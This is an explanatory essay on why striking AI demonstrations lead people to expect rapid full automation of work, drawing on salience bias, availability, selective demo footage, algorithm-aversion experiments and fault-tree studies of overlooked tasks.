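# Why impressive AI demonstrations lead people to expect rapid full automation of work

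## The inference from a demonstration to full automation

People who watch an artificial intelligence (AI) system do something remarkable often conclude that machines will soon do nearly all human work. A demonstration here means any public showing of such a system at work: a staged demo, a contest win, a record score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) or a published result. One suspected reason is that people focus on the feat and don't think about the parts of jobs that AI cannot yet do. Even if that is why they reach the conclusion, it may still be true. Recent forecasts mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but large effects on employment had not appeared by late 2026.

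The economist Robin Hanson changed careers after drawing this conclusion himself. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls reading about dramatic new AI demonstrations in 1983, as a 25-year-old physics graduate student, and thinking that AI "must be getting near where it can exceed humans at most thinking". In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes coming across articles by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat about a program called Eurisko, the successor to Lenat's mathematics program, AM. The press was full of what he calls "gushy" predictions that AI was about to transform the economy and people's jobs, and he roughly believed them. He left for Silicon Valley and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA.

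Hanson now says he was quite wrong. He decided that such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that each time many people have thought human-level AI was very near. His *This Time Isn't Different* traces booms of alarm about automation back centuries. In the podcast he derives a rough base rate from this repetition. If the same alarm has failed five times, the chance that it is right this time may be no more than one in five. This estimate has an obvious weakness, because it leaves out what the newest system can do. When the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150, which looks like an overcorrection after the AI results of 2026.

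One man's memory of his twenties is weak evidence about people in general, and this memory fits more than one explanation. Something unexpected caught his attention, but he also believed the newspapers' account of what it meant. He also went because he wanted to work on hypertext, the idea behind the World Wide Web. His story is useful mainly because it shows one person making the whole inference, from the surprise to the career.

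### Task, occupation, capability and automation

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reading a scan or calming an angry customer. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that one kind of worker does for pay. A capability is something an AI system can do under certain conditions, which may include a clearly stated problem and a person to check the answer. Automation happens when a machine takes over a task from people in ordinary use. Full automation of an occupation means that machines do all of its tasks, and full automation of work means that they do so in all or nearly all occupations.

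Automating a task can change an occupation without ending it, and the direction of the change depends on the task. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when machines take the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so less expert workers drop out and wages rise for those who stay. When machines take the most complex tasks, the remaining work needs less expertise and more people can do it. Demonstrations tend to show the hard part of a job. If Autor and Thompson are right, automating that part may open the job to more people.

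Saying that work could be automated is also different from saying that it has been. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman makes the first kind of claim. He once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, a staff of about 35 who advise the US president, and he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did then. Unlike many people who make such claims, he knows the work firsthand. His estimate still includes about ten people, and he treats whether AI *should* replace the others as a separate and more important question. Finding out what AI has replaced requires looking at who does the work now or, as Hanson prefers, at who gets paid for it.

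The same distinction applies to forecasts. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as their score on a benchmark. An automation forecast predicts how much human work AI will actually take over by a given date. A forecaster can greatly underestimate capability while greatly overestimating automation.

### The inference in four premises

To get from a demonstration to full automation, a person needs something like the following:

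1. The system did X.
2. X is among the hardest things people do.
3. What can do X can do, or soon will do, most other work.
4. Little stands between being able to do work and doing it in the economy.

So machines will soon do nearly all work.

Few people write the inference out this way, but some came close in November 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) took it as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours", which is premise 2 with a hedge.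 Premise 3 appeared three days later as the headline of a column by the journalist Wolfgang Munchau (2026), *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*.

The column is milder than its headline. Munchau expects mathematicians to keep their jobs, making sense of AI's proofs and asking new questions, and he notes that radiologists, too, still have jobs despite a famous prediction that they would lose them. He is more worried about everyone else. This is odd, since mathematicians' work is the closest to what the AI did. There may be good reasons to think other jobs are at greater risk, but they would have to come from facts about those jobs, not from the proof alone.

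Premise 1 is usually the easiest to check, but a loose description of X can imply more than the demonstration showed. Writing in October about an earlier batch of AI results in mathematics, the physicist Frank (2026) pointed out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people had given the machines both the problems and the history of work on them. "Proved a conjecture that people had already stated" is a narrower X than "did mathematics", so less follows from it.

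Premise 3 is the hardest to support. It follows from premise 2 only if a task's difficulty for people is a guide to its difficulty for machines. This assumption is old. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, some of the optimism of early AI researchers may have come from the idea that solving computer chess was roughly the same as solving AI in general. Frank objects to the newer version because mathematics, like chess, follows formal rules, whereas most of science has to discover by experiment what there is to explain. He gives a reason why skill might not carry over but does not measure how far it does, and his argument will not persuade readers who think that current systems already handle messy problems well.

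The word "soon" in premise 3 is also disputed, and the dispute is about how jobs are distributed by the computing power they require. Martin Ford, a software engineer, argued in *Rise of the Robots* that falling hardware prices could let computers displace many jobs quickly, if many jobs turned out to need about the same computing power. Hanson (2015), reviewing the book in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, answers that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement held fairly steady. He infers that jobs differ enormously in the machine power they require and are spread fairly evenly along that scale. If they were spread evenly across ten orders of magnitude, a machine ten times as powerful as the last one could do only another tenth of them, however astonishing the improvement looked. If instead half of all jobs sat close together just beyond what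 machines can do today, the next improvement could automate half the economy. Hanson sees no particular reason to expect such a clump. But the steady rate of past displacement cannot rule one out, because a clump that machines have not yet reached would not have affected that rate.

A person can accept all of this and still reject premise 4. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, does roughly that in a conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He separates four stages: improving the models, building products on them, early adoption, and reorganising work around them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun. In his experience, the public tends to take rising benchmark scores to mean that AI agents are about to take everyone's job. That conclusion confuses the first stage with the later ones.

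### The salience explanation

Salience bias, the tendency to give what stands out more weight than it warrants as evidence, may explain why people pass so quickly over premises 3 and 4. In *Salience*, the economist Shleifer (2022) reviews research on how contrast with the surroundings, surprise, and prominence draw attention involuntarily. This can distort a choice by distracting people from relevant factors. A machine's proof of a problem that had stood for 167 years ranks high on all three. Applied to AI, the explanation consists of two claims that need separate tests.

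*The feat gets too much weight.* The claim is that people overestimate how strongly a striking feat indicates that full automation is near. The weight it deserves depends on how much more likely the feat would be if full automation were near than if it were far off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives full automation within ten years a 20% chance, and then a system performs the feat. If the feat is twice as likely when full automation is near, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) raises the 20% to about 33%. Someone who reacts as if it were ten times as likely ends up at about 71%.

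Experiments could support the claim that people overrate impressive feats as signs of coming automation. Researchers might give two groups the same facts about a system, vividly to one and dully to the other, and find that the first group forecasts more automation. A record of forecasts that jumped after demonstrations and then proved too high would also support the claim. If forecasters changed their views sharply after a feat and turned out to be right or still too cautious, that would count against it. But if only their capability forecasts proved too low, they might still have overrated the feat as a sign of what would happen to jobs. Frequent discussion of feats is not enough to establish the claim. Hanson complains that Ford's book gives far more room to impressive demonstrations, such as self-driving cars and IBM's quiz-show champion Watson, than to its other three reasons for alarm.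 That is suggestive, but the number of pages Ford gives a reason is a poor measure of how much it persuaded him.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, would reject the charge of overweighting altogether. Twenty years ago, he writes, even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving major mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, would be a sign that it was time to panic. AI has since solved such problems, and he has no patience with people who now say that this was never the real test. This is a strong reply, because a sign that people named in advance doesn't depend on how impressive it looked when it came. However, the sceptics had in mind a sign that AI might take over the world, not that employers would soon hand over most jobs to it.

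*Unseen tasks get too little weight.* Unseen tasks are the parts of human work that a demonstration does not show and that the person judging does not think of. Suppose a job consists of ten equally large tasks. An outsider thinks of four of them, correctly judges that AI can do three, and concludes that AI can do 75% of the job. AI can do only one of the other six tasks, so the correct figure is 40%. The outsider's estimate is too high because it leaves out those six tasks.

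This claim would be supported if people who first listed what a worker does all day gave lower estimates of automation than people who made no list. If the list made no difference, that would cast doubt on the claim. It would also help if people expected less automation in work they know well than in work they know from outside, though pride or wishful thinking could produce the same pattern. The claim could not explain why expectations are too high if the forgotten tasks were easy for AI, since forgetting them would then make estimates too low.

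Either claim could be true without the other. If both were true, they would explain why people expect full automation after seeing a demonstration, but they wouldn't make full automation any less likely, because a belief held for bad reasons can still be true.

### Two other routes to the same conclusion

Some people expect full automation soon without leaning on any single feat, and the salience explanation does not obviously apply to them.

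One such argument extends a measured trend. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the tasks need little new thinking. Such a forecast rests on a series of results, including unimpressive ones, but it also assumes that the measured tasks represent the rest of work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calls relying on benchmarks for this purpose fundamentally flawed and compares it to searching under the streetlight. Its example is GDPval, a costly OpenAI benchmark of realistic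 job tasks that took the work of hundreds of experts. A trend can therefore leave out unseen tasks as easily as a person can overlook them.

The other argument is that AI will speed up its own development. Once AI does most of the research that improves AI, it may soon be able to do the tasks it still cannot. This argument assumes only that AI will learn to do AI research, and does not depend on mathematics being the highest form of human thought. The Redwood author put the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about double an earlier estimate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a related milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One of the group's forecasters moved the median date for this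 milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group shortened its forecasts again that November.

Neither argument needs premise 2, and both replace the leap in premise 3 with something easier to check. Both still need premise 4. AI as Normal Technology takes self-improving AI seriously as a possible break with the past, but Narayanan still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. New medical treatments, for instance, need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, and faster computer-based research does not by itself shorten them.

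In practice, people mix these arguments. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats time horizons, AI's first steps in building itself and a mathematical breakthrough as separate pieces of evidence, alongside AI's continuing struggles to run a business. One way to tell which argument a forecast relies on is to see how much it changes after a famous result. Someone who relies on a trend should hardly change their date when a new proof arrives about when they expected it from the trend.

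## Why a vivid success or failure carries too much weight

Suppose someone watches a video of a robot folding laundry and concludes that machines will soon do most housework. Several different mistakes could lead to that conclusion. The viewer may give the video too much weight simply because it is striking, which is salience bias. Or the viewer may use the availability heuristic, which means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. If robots' successes at household jobs come to mind easily, the viewer may conclude that they are common. The viewer may also never ask how many earlier robot videos led to a useful product. This is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common an outcome was before the new evidence arrived.

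These mistakes can occur separately. Salience bias can distort a judgement even when people have all the evidence in front of them and don't need to remember anything. Availability can mislead people about things that are not striking, such as the spelling of ordinary words. The difference affects which remedy works. Hanson's rough estimate that an alarm about automation has a one-in-five chance of being right can help people who don't know the base rate, but it doesn't help someone who knows it and still gives the newest feat too much weight.

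### Examples that come to mind easily

In one of the studies in *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people a recording of 39 names. Some lists combined 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, with 20 less famous men. Others combined 19 very famous men with 20 less famous women, such as Lana Turner. Of the 99 people who then judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. A separate group of 86 tried to write the names down, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

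The true difference was a single name, so this experiment shows the direction in which memory biases a judgement but not how large a difference it can hide. The study of letters gives a better idea of the size. In it, 152 people judged whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place in words of three or more letters, but people find it easier to think of words by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters. The median guess was that each letter appeared twice as often in first place as in third. For K the truth is roughly the reverse, so the typical guess was off by a factor of about four. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

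Tversky and Kahneman picked these letters because they break the usual pattern. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, so judging by ease of recall would have worked well for the others. Ease of recall is usually a fair guide to how common something is, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall, as in news about AI. People remember an AI system's proof of a famous conjecture or its funny mistakes, but they forget an ordinary error in an invoice it filled in.

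All ten of Tversky and Kahneman's studies concern frequencies, or probabilities that reduce to frequencies. Full automation would happen at most once, and Tversky and Kahneman discuss such one-off events without testing how people judge their likelihood. Their results make it likely that people overestimate how often AI succeeds, but do not show that people go on to expect full automation.

### How much extra weight a striking outcome gets

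The economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, turned salience into a formula for choices between two gambles. Their model compares what the gambles would pay in each possible outcome, *x* from one and *y* from the other. A simple measure of how much the outcome stands out is

|*x* − *y*| / (|*x*| + |*y*| + θ)

where θ is a positive constant. A gap of $100 stands out more between $0 and $100 than between $2,400 and $2,500. The person then ranks the outcomes, with rank *k* = 1 for the one that stands out most, and replaces each outcome's true probability *p* with the weight

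*p*δᵏ / Σ*p*δᵏ

where the sum runs over all the outcomes and δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the weights equal the true probabilities. As δ falls towards 0, the person comes to think only about the most striking outcome.

One of their examples is a choice between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with a probability of 33%, $2,400 with 66% and nothing with 1%. The gamble is worth $2,409 on average, yet most people take the certain money. Getting nothing contrasts most sharply with the certain $2,400, so it has rank 1. If δ is 0.7, an illustrative value, the weight on getting nothing rises from 1% to about 1.8% and the gamble's apparent value drops to about $2,398.

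Under the same rule, someone might give near-total automation within ten years a 5% chance. That outcome stands out far more than life going on much as before, so with δ still at 0.7, its weight rises to about 7%. For the 5% to feel like an even chance, δ would have to be about 0.05, meaning the person could hardly think about anything else. On this model, a moderate degree of salience bias does not take anyone from doubt to near-certainty. People who change their minds that much probably also have a mistaken belief about what the feat shows. The model also describes choices, which can differ from forecasts. Someone might change careers as if automation were likely and still answer "5%" in a survey.

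In the model, a striking fact can mislead people even when it is true. Shleifer gives the example of a salesman who truthfully tells a customer that a phone can break, then sells them overpriced insurance that leaves them worse off. An honest AI demonstration can mislead people in the same way. Practice may help, since experienced drivers are not usually distracted when someone suddenly appears on the pavement. If the same is true of AI, people who follow it every week should react less to each new feat than people who hear of one a year.

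### The best of twenty tries

Viewers can also misjudge a system without any bias of their own, because developers choose what to show them. Suppose a developer films 20 tries and releases the best one. A system that always succeeds is certain to produce a success, but a system that succeeds only 10% of the time still has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of producing at least one. A released success is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with the reliable system as with the poor one. If the developer had released one try picked at random, a success would have been 10 times as likely with the reliable system.

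If a viewer thinks the system must be one of these two kinds and gives it a 20% chance of being the reliable kind, the selected success should raise that to about 22%. A success on a randomly chosen try should raise it to about 71%. A viewer who doesn't know about the other 19 tries will mistake the selected success for a random one and jump to 71%. The released success proves that the system can sometimes do the task, but it gives almost no information about how often.

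Editing can mislead viewers further. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to watch a person's hands and drawings live and chat about them aloud. Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, and had cut the delays and shortened the replies. At one point the model seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures. According to Google's own write-up, the prompt included a hint that it was a game. The model did produce the answer, but the task was easier than viewers thought.

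Selection matters much less when a weak system would almost never succeed. With a one-in-10,000 chance per try, a weak system has only a 0.2% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, so a reliable system is about 500 times as likely to have a success to show. A computer-checked proof is even stronger evidence, because editing a demonstration can't make an invalid proof valid, and the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Selection can still hide how many other problems the system failed to solve and how much help people gave it.

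Failed tries also matter less to users when a computer can check the answers. A system that succeeds 10% of the time will produce a correct answer within 20 tries 88% of the time, and the user never has to look at the wrong ones. If a person has to find the correct answer among the 20, that may take longer than doing the work. The same success rate can therefore be nearly good enough to automate one task and useless for another.

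### Visible errors and algorithm aversion

Visible failures can lower people's expectations, just as selected successes raise them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants to see how people respond when they watch an algorithm make mistakes. Participants forecast either how successful business-school applicants had turned out to be or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They could tie a cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, which in most of the studies meant their own. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts next to the true results, a human's forecasts, both or neither before choosing. In the other study, everyone saw both.

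The model was more accurate every time. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error on the applicants and 90–97% more on the airline rankings. Even so, people who had seen the model perform were less willing to bet on it. According to the counts in *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, 57% of people in the largest study who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Most people who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the human (610 of 741 across the five studies). They still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allow this comparison the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not reduce people's willingness to bet on the human by a similar amount.

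In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had watched only the model expected 15, which was closer to the true figure of 6. This second group still expected the model to beat them, by 15 states to 9 on average, yet 56% of them bet on themselves. The first group's estimate may matter most for forecasts of AI, because people who know nothing of a machine's record may expect far too much of it. An ordinary run of mistakes then lowers their expectations without necessarily making them too low.

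Dietvorst and colleagues also describe a vivid success, Nate Silver's election model, which correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential race. Many journalists called it a triumph for statistical prediction, but the researchers doubted that this enthusiasm would extend to algorithms that visibly make mistakes.

Later research suggests that the aversion is weaker and depends more on circumstances. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found in experiments that it disappeared as the AI error people saw became smaller. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that varied widely between contexts. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task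 needs no personal touch. People don't seem to have a general dislike of machines strong enough to cancel out the effect of impressive feats.

Participants in Dietvorst's experiments learned the right answer after each practice forecast, which rarely happens at work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools and afterwards still believed they had saved time. The result suggests that using AI does not by itself correct an inflated view of it, although AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In Qi and Wang's own mathematical model, workers who overrate an AI system put in too little effort, so a more capable system can lead to worse results.

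### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, many people enjoyed asking leading chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" and being told two instead of three. Language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, so spelling is awkward for them, and failing at it reveals little about whether they can draft a contract. But a child can catch the mistake, which makes it memorable and easy to pass on. Dreyfuss and Raux, in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), find that when an AI system fails at a task that is easy for humans, people treat the failure as strong evidence against the system's abilities in general. Results from a field experiment with a parenting chatbot were consistent with this.

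Such errors lead people to lower their capability forecasts, often by too much. How much they should affect automation forecasts is harder to judge. An employer who needs every invoice to be right has good reason to worry about a system that fails in ways nobody would predict, even if it rarely fails.

### Successes that stop counting

Another habit lowers expectations even when AI succeeds. Once a machine can do a task, people often stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. The writer Pamela McCorduck described this pattern in a 1979 history of AI, and people usually credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the quip that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Someone who reasons this way discounts each success as it arrives, so after a hundred successes they will think AI is no closer to human ability than it was before the first. Aaronson was describing this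 habit when he complained about people who now deny that famous mathematical problems were ever the real test.

Changing the standard can also be reasonable. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching through vast numbers of positions, and it could only play chess. Before then, it was plausible that a machine would need broadly useful abilities to beat the world champion, so people who stopped treating chess as a sign of general ability had learned something from the match. A sceptic who drops a standard should be able to say what they learned about how the machine succeeded and name another task that would change their mind.

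Whether people call software intelligent matters less for automation than for arguments about intelligence, because an employer can replace a clerk with software that nobody calls intelligent. People who reserve the word for what machines cannot yet do may therefore underestimate automation already under way.

### Experiments on what people believe about AI

Several experiments show people how an AI system performs and then measure what they believe about it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), participants saw a language model's answer to one question and said whether it changed their view of how the model would do on another. These inferences matter because a model that beats its rival on every question can still be less useful if people rely on it for questions it cannot answer.

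Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) rated an AI system's accuracy from 0 to 100, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyzes 7,200 trials of this kind, in which 240 people worked on grammar, travel and questions about images. For *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), researchers gave people a browser assistant with either one function or three and asked how intelligent it seemed. Participants in these studies judged what a particular system could do now or would get right next, and were not asked when machines would take over people's work.

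We found no experiment that shows people an AI feat or failure and then measures their automation timelines. Some experiments do something close to one of these but not the other. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked whether, in 10 to 20 years, AI systems would be at least as good as doctors at managing treatment, but it varied the language used about AI.

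UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that did measure timelines. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated. The dates made little difference to these estimates, and only the group told 2060 became significantly more worried about losing work, perhaps because a distant date seemed more believable. Dry statements from experts may move people less than a striking feat would, as the salience explanation predicts. It is equally possible that people's views about automation are hard to change by any means, in which case striking feats would have little effect either.

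Information about jobs can have more effect. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. Scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labour market reduced their concern, though their response depended on their earlier beliefs. Some of the concern may therefore have come from not knowing how automation affects jobs, which a vivid success does not explain.

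*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered in June, comes closer to testing salience. They planned to survey 1,500 people about the labour market and show a random half the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools" before the questions. They had posted no results on the registry. If the reminder alone makes people expect fewer jobs, that would be evidence that attention to AI changes expectations without new information. It would not isolate the effect of impressive feats, because the phrase names none and some respondents may think of a failure, such as AI miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

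## Why unseen tasks drop out of the estimate

A demonstration shows part of a job, so anyone judging the whole job has to think of the rest unaided. People tend to do this badly, even in fields they know well. The classic evidence is an experiment about cars that won't start.

In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how people read a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full diagram, of reasons a car might not start, had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw this version, while two smaller groups saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". Everyone imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays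 each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which students used a diagram to estimate why cars fail to start. The 93 students with the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Another 29 students saw a diagram without those three branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they should have put about 47% of failures under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. The researchers then repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

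| Who judged | Branches left out | "All other problems" with the full diagram | Where it should have risen to | Where it rose to | Part of the missing share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

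Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems harsh, since with the same branches missing, the mechanics recovered 41% of the missing share and the students only 16%. There were only 29 mechanics, so chance may explain some of the gap, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found, in a later experiment, that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

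Students assigned the rest of the missing share to the branches they could see. They blamed the battery for 26% of failures when they had the full diagram and for 43% when they had a short one. Someone who watches an AI system write a financial analyst's report could similarly overestimate, by a wide margin, how much of the analyst's week goes to writing reports.

In a further study, people who saw a short diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This result bears most directly on automation because, if it carries over, a person who can think of only a few ways that automating a job could fail will be too confident that it will succeed.

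The researchers compared one group's guesses with another's, not with actual breakdowns. The results therefore show that people give inconsistent answers when the description changes, but not which answer is closer to the truth. The students with the full diagram may have overrated the ignition because it was on the page. The instructions also called the named branches "major deficiencies", so a student could reasonably have assumed that anything left out was minor, though mechanics had less reason to assume that.

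### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description *A* has some support, *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. If exactly one of *A* and *B* is true, the person's probability for *A* is

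*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Suppose someone is judging whether AI can do a bookkeeper's job. In this invented example, they assign a support of 70 to "AI can do it" and 30 to "everything else", which covers the chance that AI fails at some other part of the job. Their probability that AI can do the job is 70/100, or 70%. Now a bookkeeper names some of the other parts, such as chasing a client for missing receipts or noticing that a supplier has billed twice under two names. If the named tasks together get a support of 60 in place of the 30, the probability falls to 70/130, or about 54%, even though the job and the AI system haven't changed. Something similar may happen to AI researchers, who in surveys give much later dates for automating every occupation than for machines that can do every task.

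The theory assumes that a general description has no more support than its parts do when they are listed separately. One consequence is subadditivity, which means that people give a whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts one by one. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 students and staff at Stanford one course a student had taken and asked how likely each of four subjects was to be the student's main one. The subject had to be economics, political science, psychology or sociology, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. For all but seven people the total was higher. Other researchers have found the same in physicians and options traders.

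Koehler and colleagues give two reasons why naming the parts could raise their support. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or it may make possibilities they already knew about stand out more. When people forecast automation, a reminder helps them consider something they had missed, but making known possibilities stand out more is salience bias in the opposite direction and could make them too sceptical.

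They also found that people neglect the alternatives more when the option in front of them looks strong. In their model, the support for "everything else" is the summed support of its parts multiplied by a discount

*w* = 1 − *b* × *s*(*A*)

where *b* is a positive constant. In the bookkeeping example the parts have a support of 60 when named and 30 when not, so *w* is 0.5, and *b* must be about 0.007. Suppose a striking demonstration then raises the support for "AI can do it" from 70 to 90. The discount *w* falls to about 0.36, so the support for everything else drops from 30 to about 21, and the judged probability climbs from 70% to 81%. If the support for everything else had stayed at 30, the probability would have reached only 75%.

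If people respond to AI this way, the two halves of the salience explanation are connected, because a feat would both add to the apparent evidence for automation and make people less inclined to think about the rest of the job, even though it gave them no information about it. The model fitted the data well when Koehler and colleagues tested it on subjects such as students' courses and crime suspects. It is a guess that AI demonstrations have the same effect, but it would be easy to test.

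### Work that outsiders cannot list

The students in the fault-tree experiment could have recovered the missing branches by thinking harder, since most people know that cars have an ignition. Thinking harder helps less with somebody else's job. Some of the work is tacit, meaning people can do it without being able to explain how, as when a receptionist hears in a caller's voice that the matter can't wait. Some depends on facts about one workplace, such as which manager has to hear about a problem before the meeting. A lot of the work never appears in a job description because nobody thought of it as a task. Even workers could not write all of this down, but they know more of it than outsiders do, which may be one reason they tend to expect less automation in their own jobs than in other people's.

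The software engineer Steve Newman goes further in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023). He argues that some parts of a problem are invisible to everyone until someone has solved the earlier parts, so progress can make the remaining problem look bigger. His main example is driving, and a taxi driver's job illustrates this.

An outsider asked what a taxi driver does might say that the driver steers, brakes, obeys the signals and finds the address. Engineers building a driverless car first had to keep it in its lane before they could put it on real roads, where it met rubbish blowing across its path. It had to cope with rubbish before it could cover enough miles to meet fire crews closing off a street. By then people had begun putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars to confuse them, which Newman had never heard anyone predict. A car run by the company Cruise drove into a construction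 site and got stuck in wet concrete.

Besides driving, a taxi driver lifts suitcases into the boot, wakes passengers who have fallen asleep, hands back forgotten phones and decides whether someone is too drunk to travel alone. If a passenger gets out and leaves the door open, the driver shuts it. Hardly anyone would list shutting the door as part of the job until there was no driver to do it.

Suppose people know of *N* obstacles, and solving each obstacle reveals *r* new ones on average. If *r* is below 1, the total number to solve is *N*/(1 − *r*). Ten known obstacles become 20 if *r* is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.9. An observer who sees eight of the original ten solved will think the work is nearly finished, but even when *r* is 0.5, those eight are less than half of the total.

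Newman drew too strong a conclusion from this. He expected human-level AI to take decades, and he wrote that estimates based on what AI can currently do "are always likely to be optimistic". Since then, forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low, and Waymo has been selling driverless rides in several US cities. New obstacles did keep appearing, but engineering and better models removed many of them faster than he expected. His argument is a good reason to think any list of obstacles is incomplete, but we can't infer from it how long the missing ones will last.

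He also noticed that the tests AI was passing in 2023, from handwriting recognition to the bar exam, were tasks an employer could give a new hire in the first five minutes. AI systems now complete software projects that take skilled people far longer. It is still useful to ask whether a new hire could start on a demonstrated task in the first five minutes, because such a task requires no knowledge of the particular workplace. In a demonstration, the developer has often supplied whatever background the system needed.

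### When the missing tasks don't matter

How far forgotten tasks distort an estimate depends on how well AI does them. Let *u* be the share of a job that the person judging does not think of, *p* the share of the visible work that AI can do, and *q* the share of the unseen work that it can do. The person's estimate for the whole job is *p*, and it is too high by

*u* × (*p* − *q*)

If half of a job is unseen, and AI can do 80% of the visible work but 30% of the unseen work, someone who considers only the visible work will estimate that AI can do 80% of the job, which is 25 percentage points too high. The estimate would be correct if AI could also do 80% of the unseen work, however much of the job that person overlooked.

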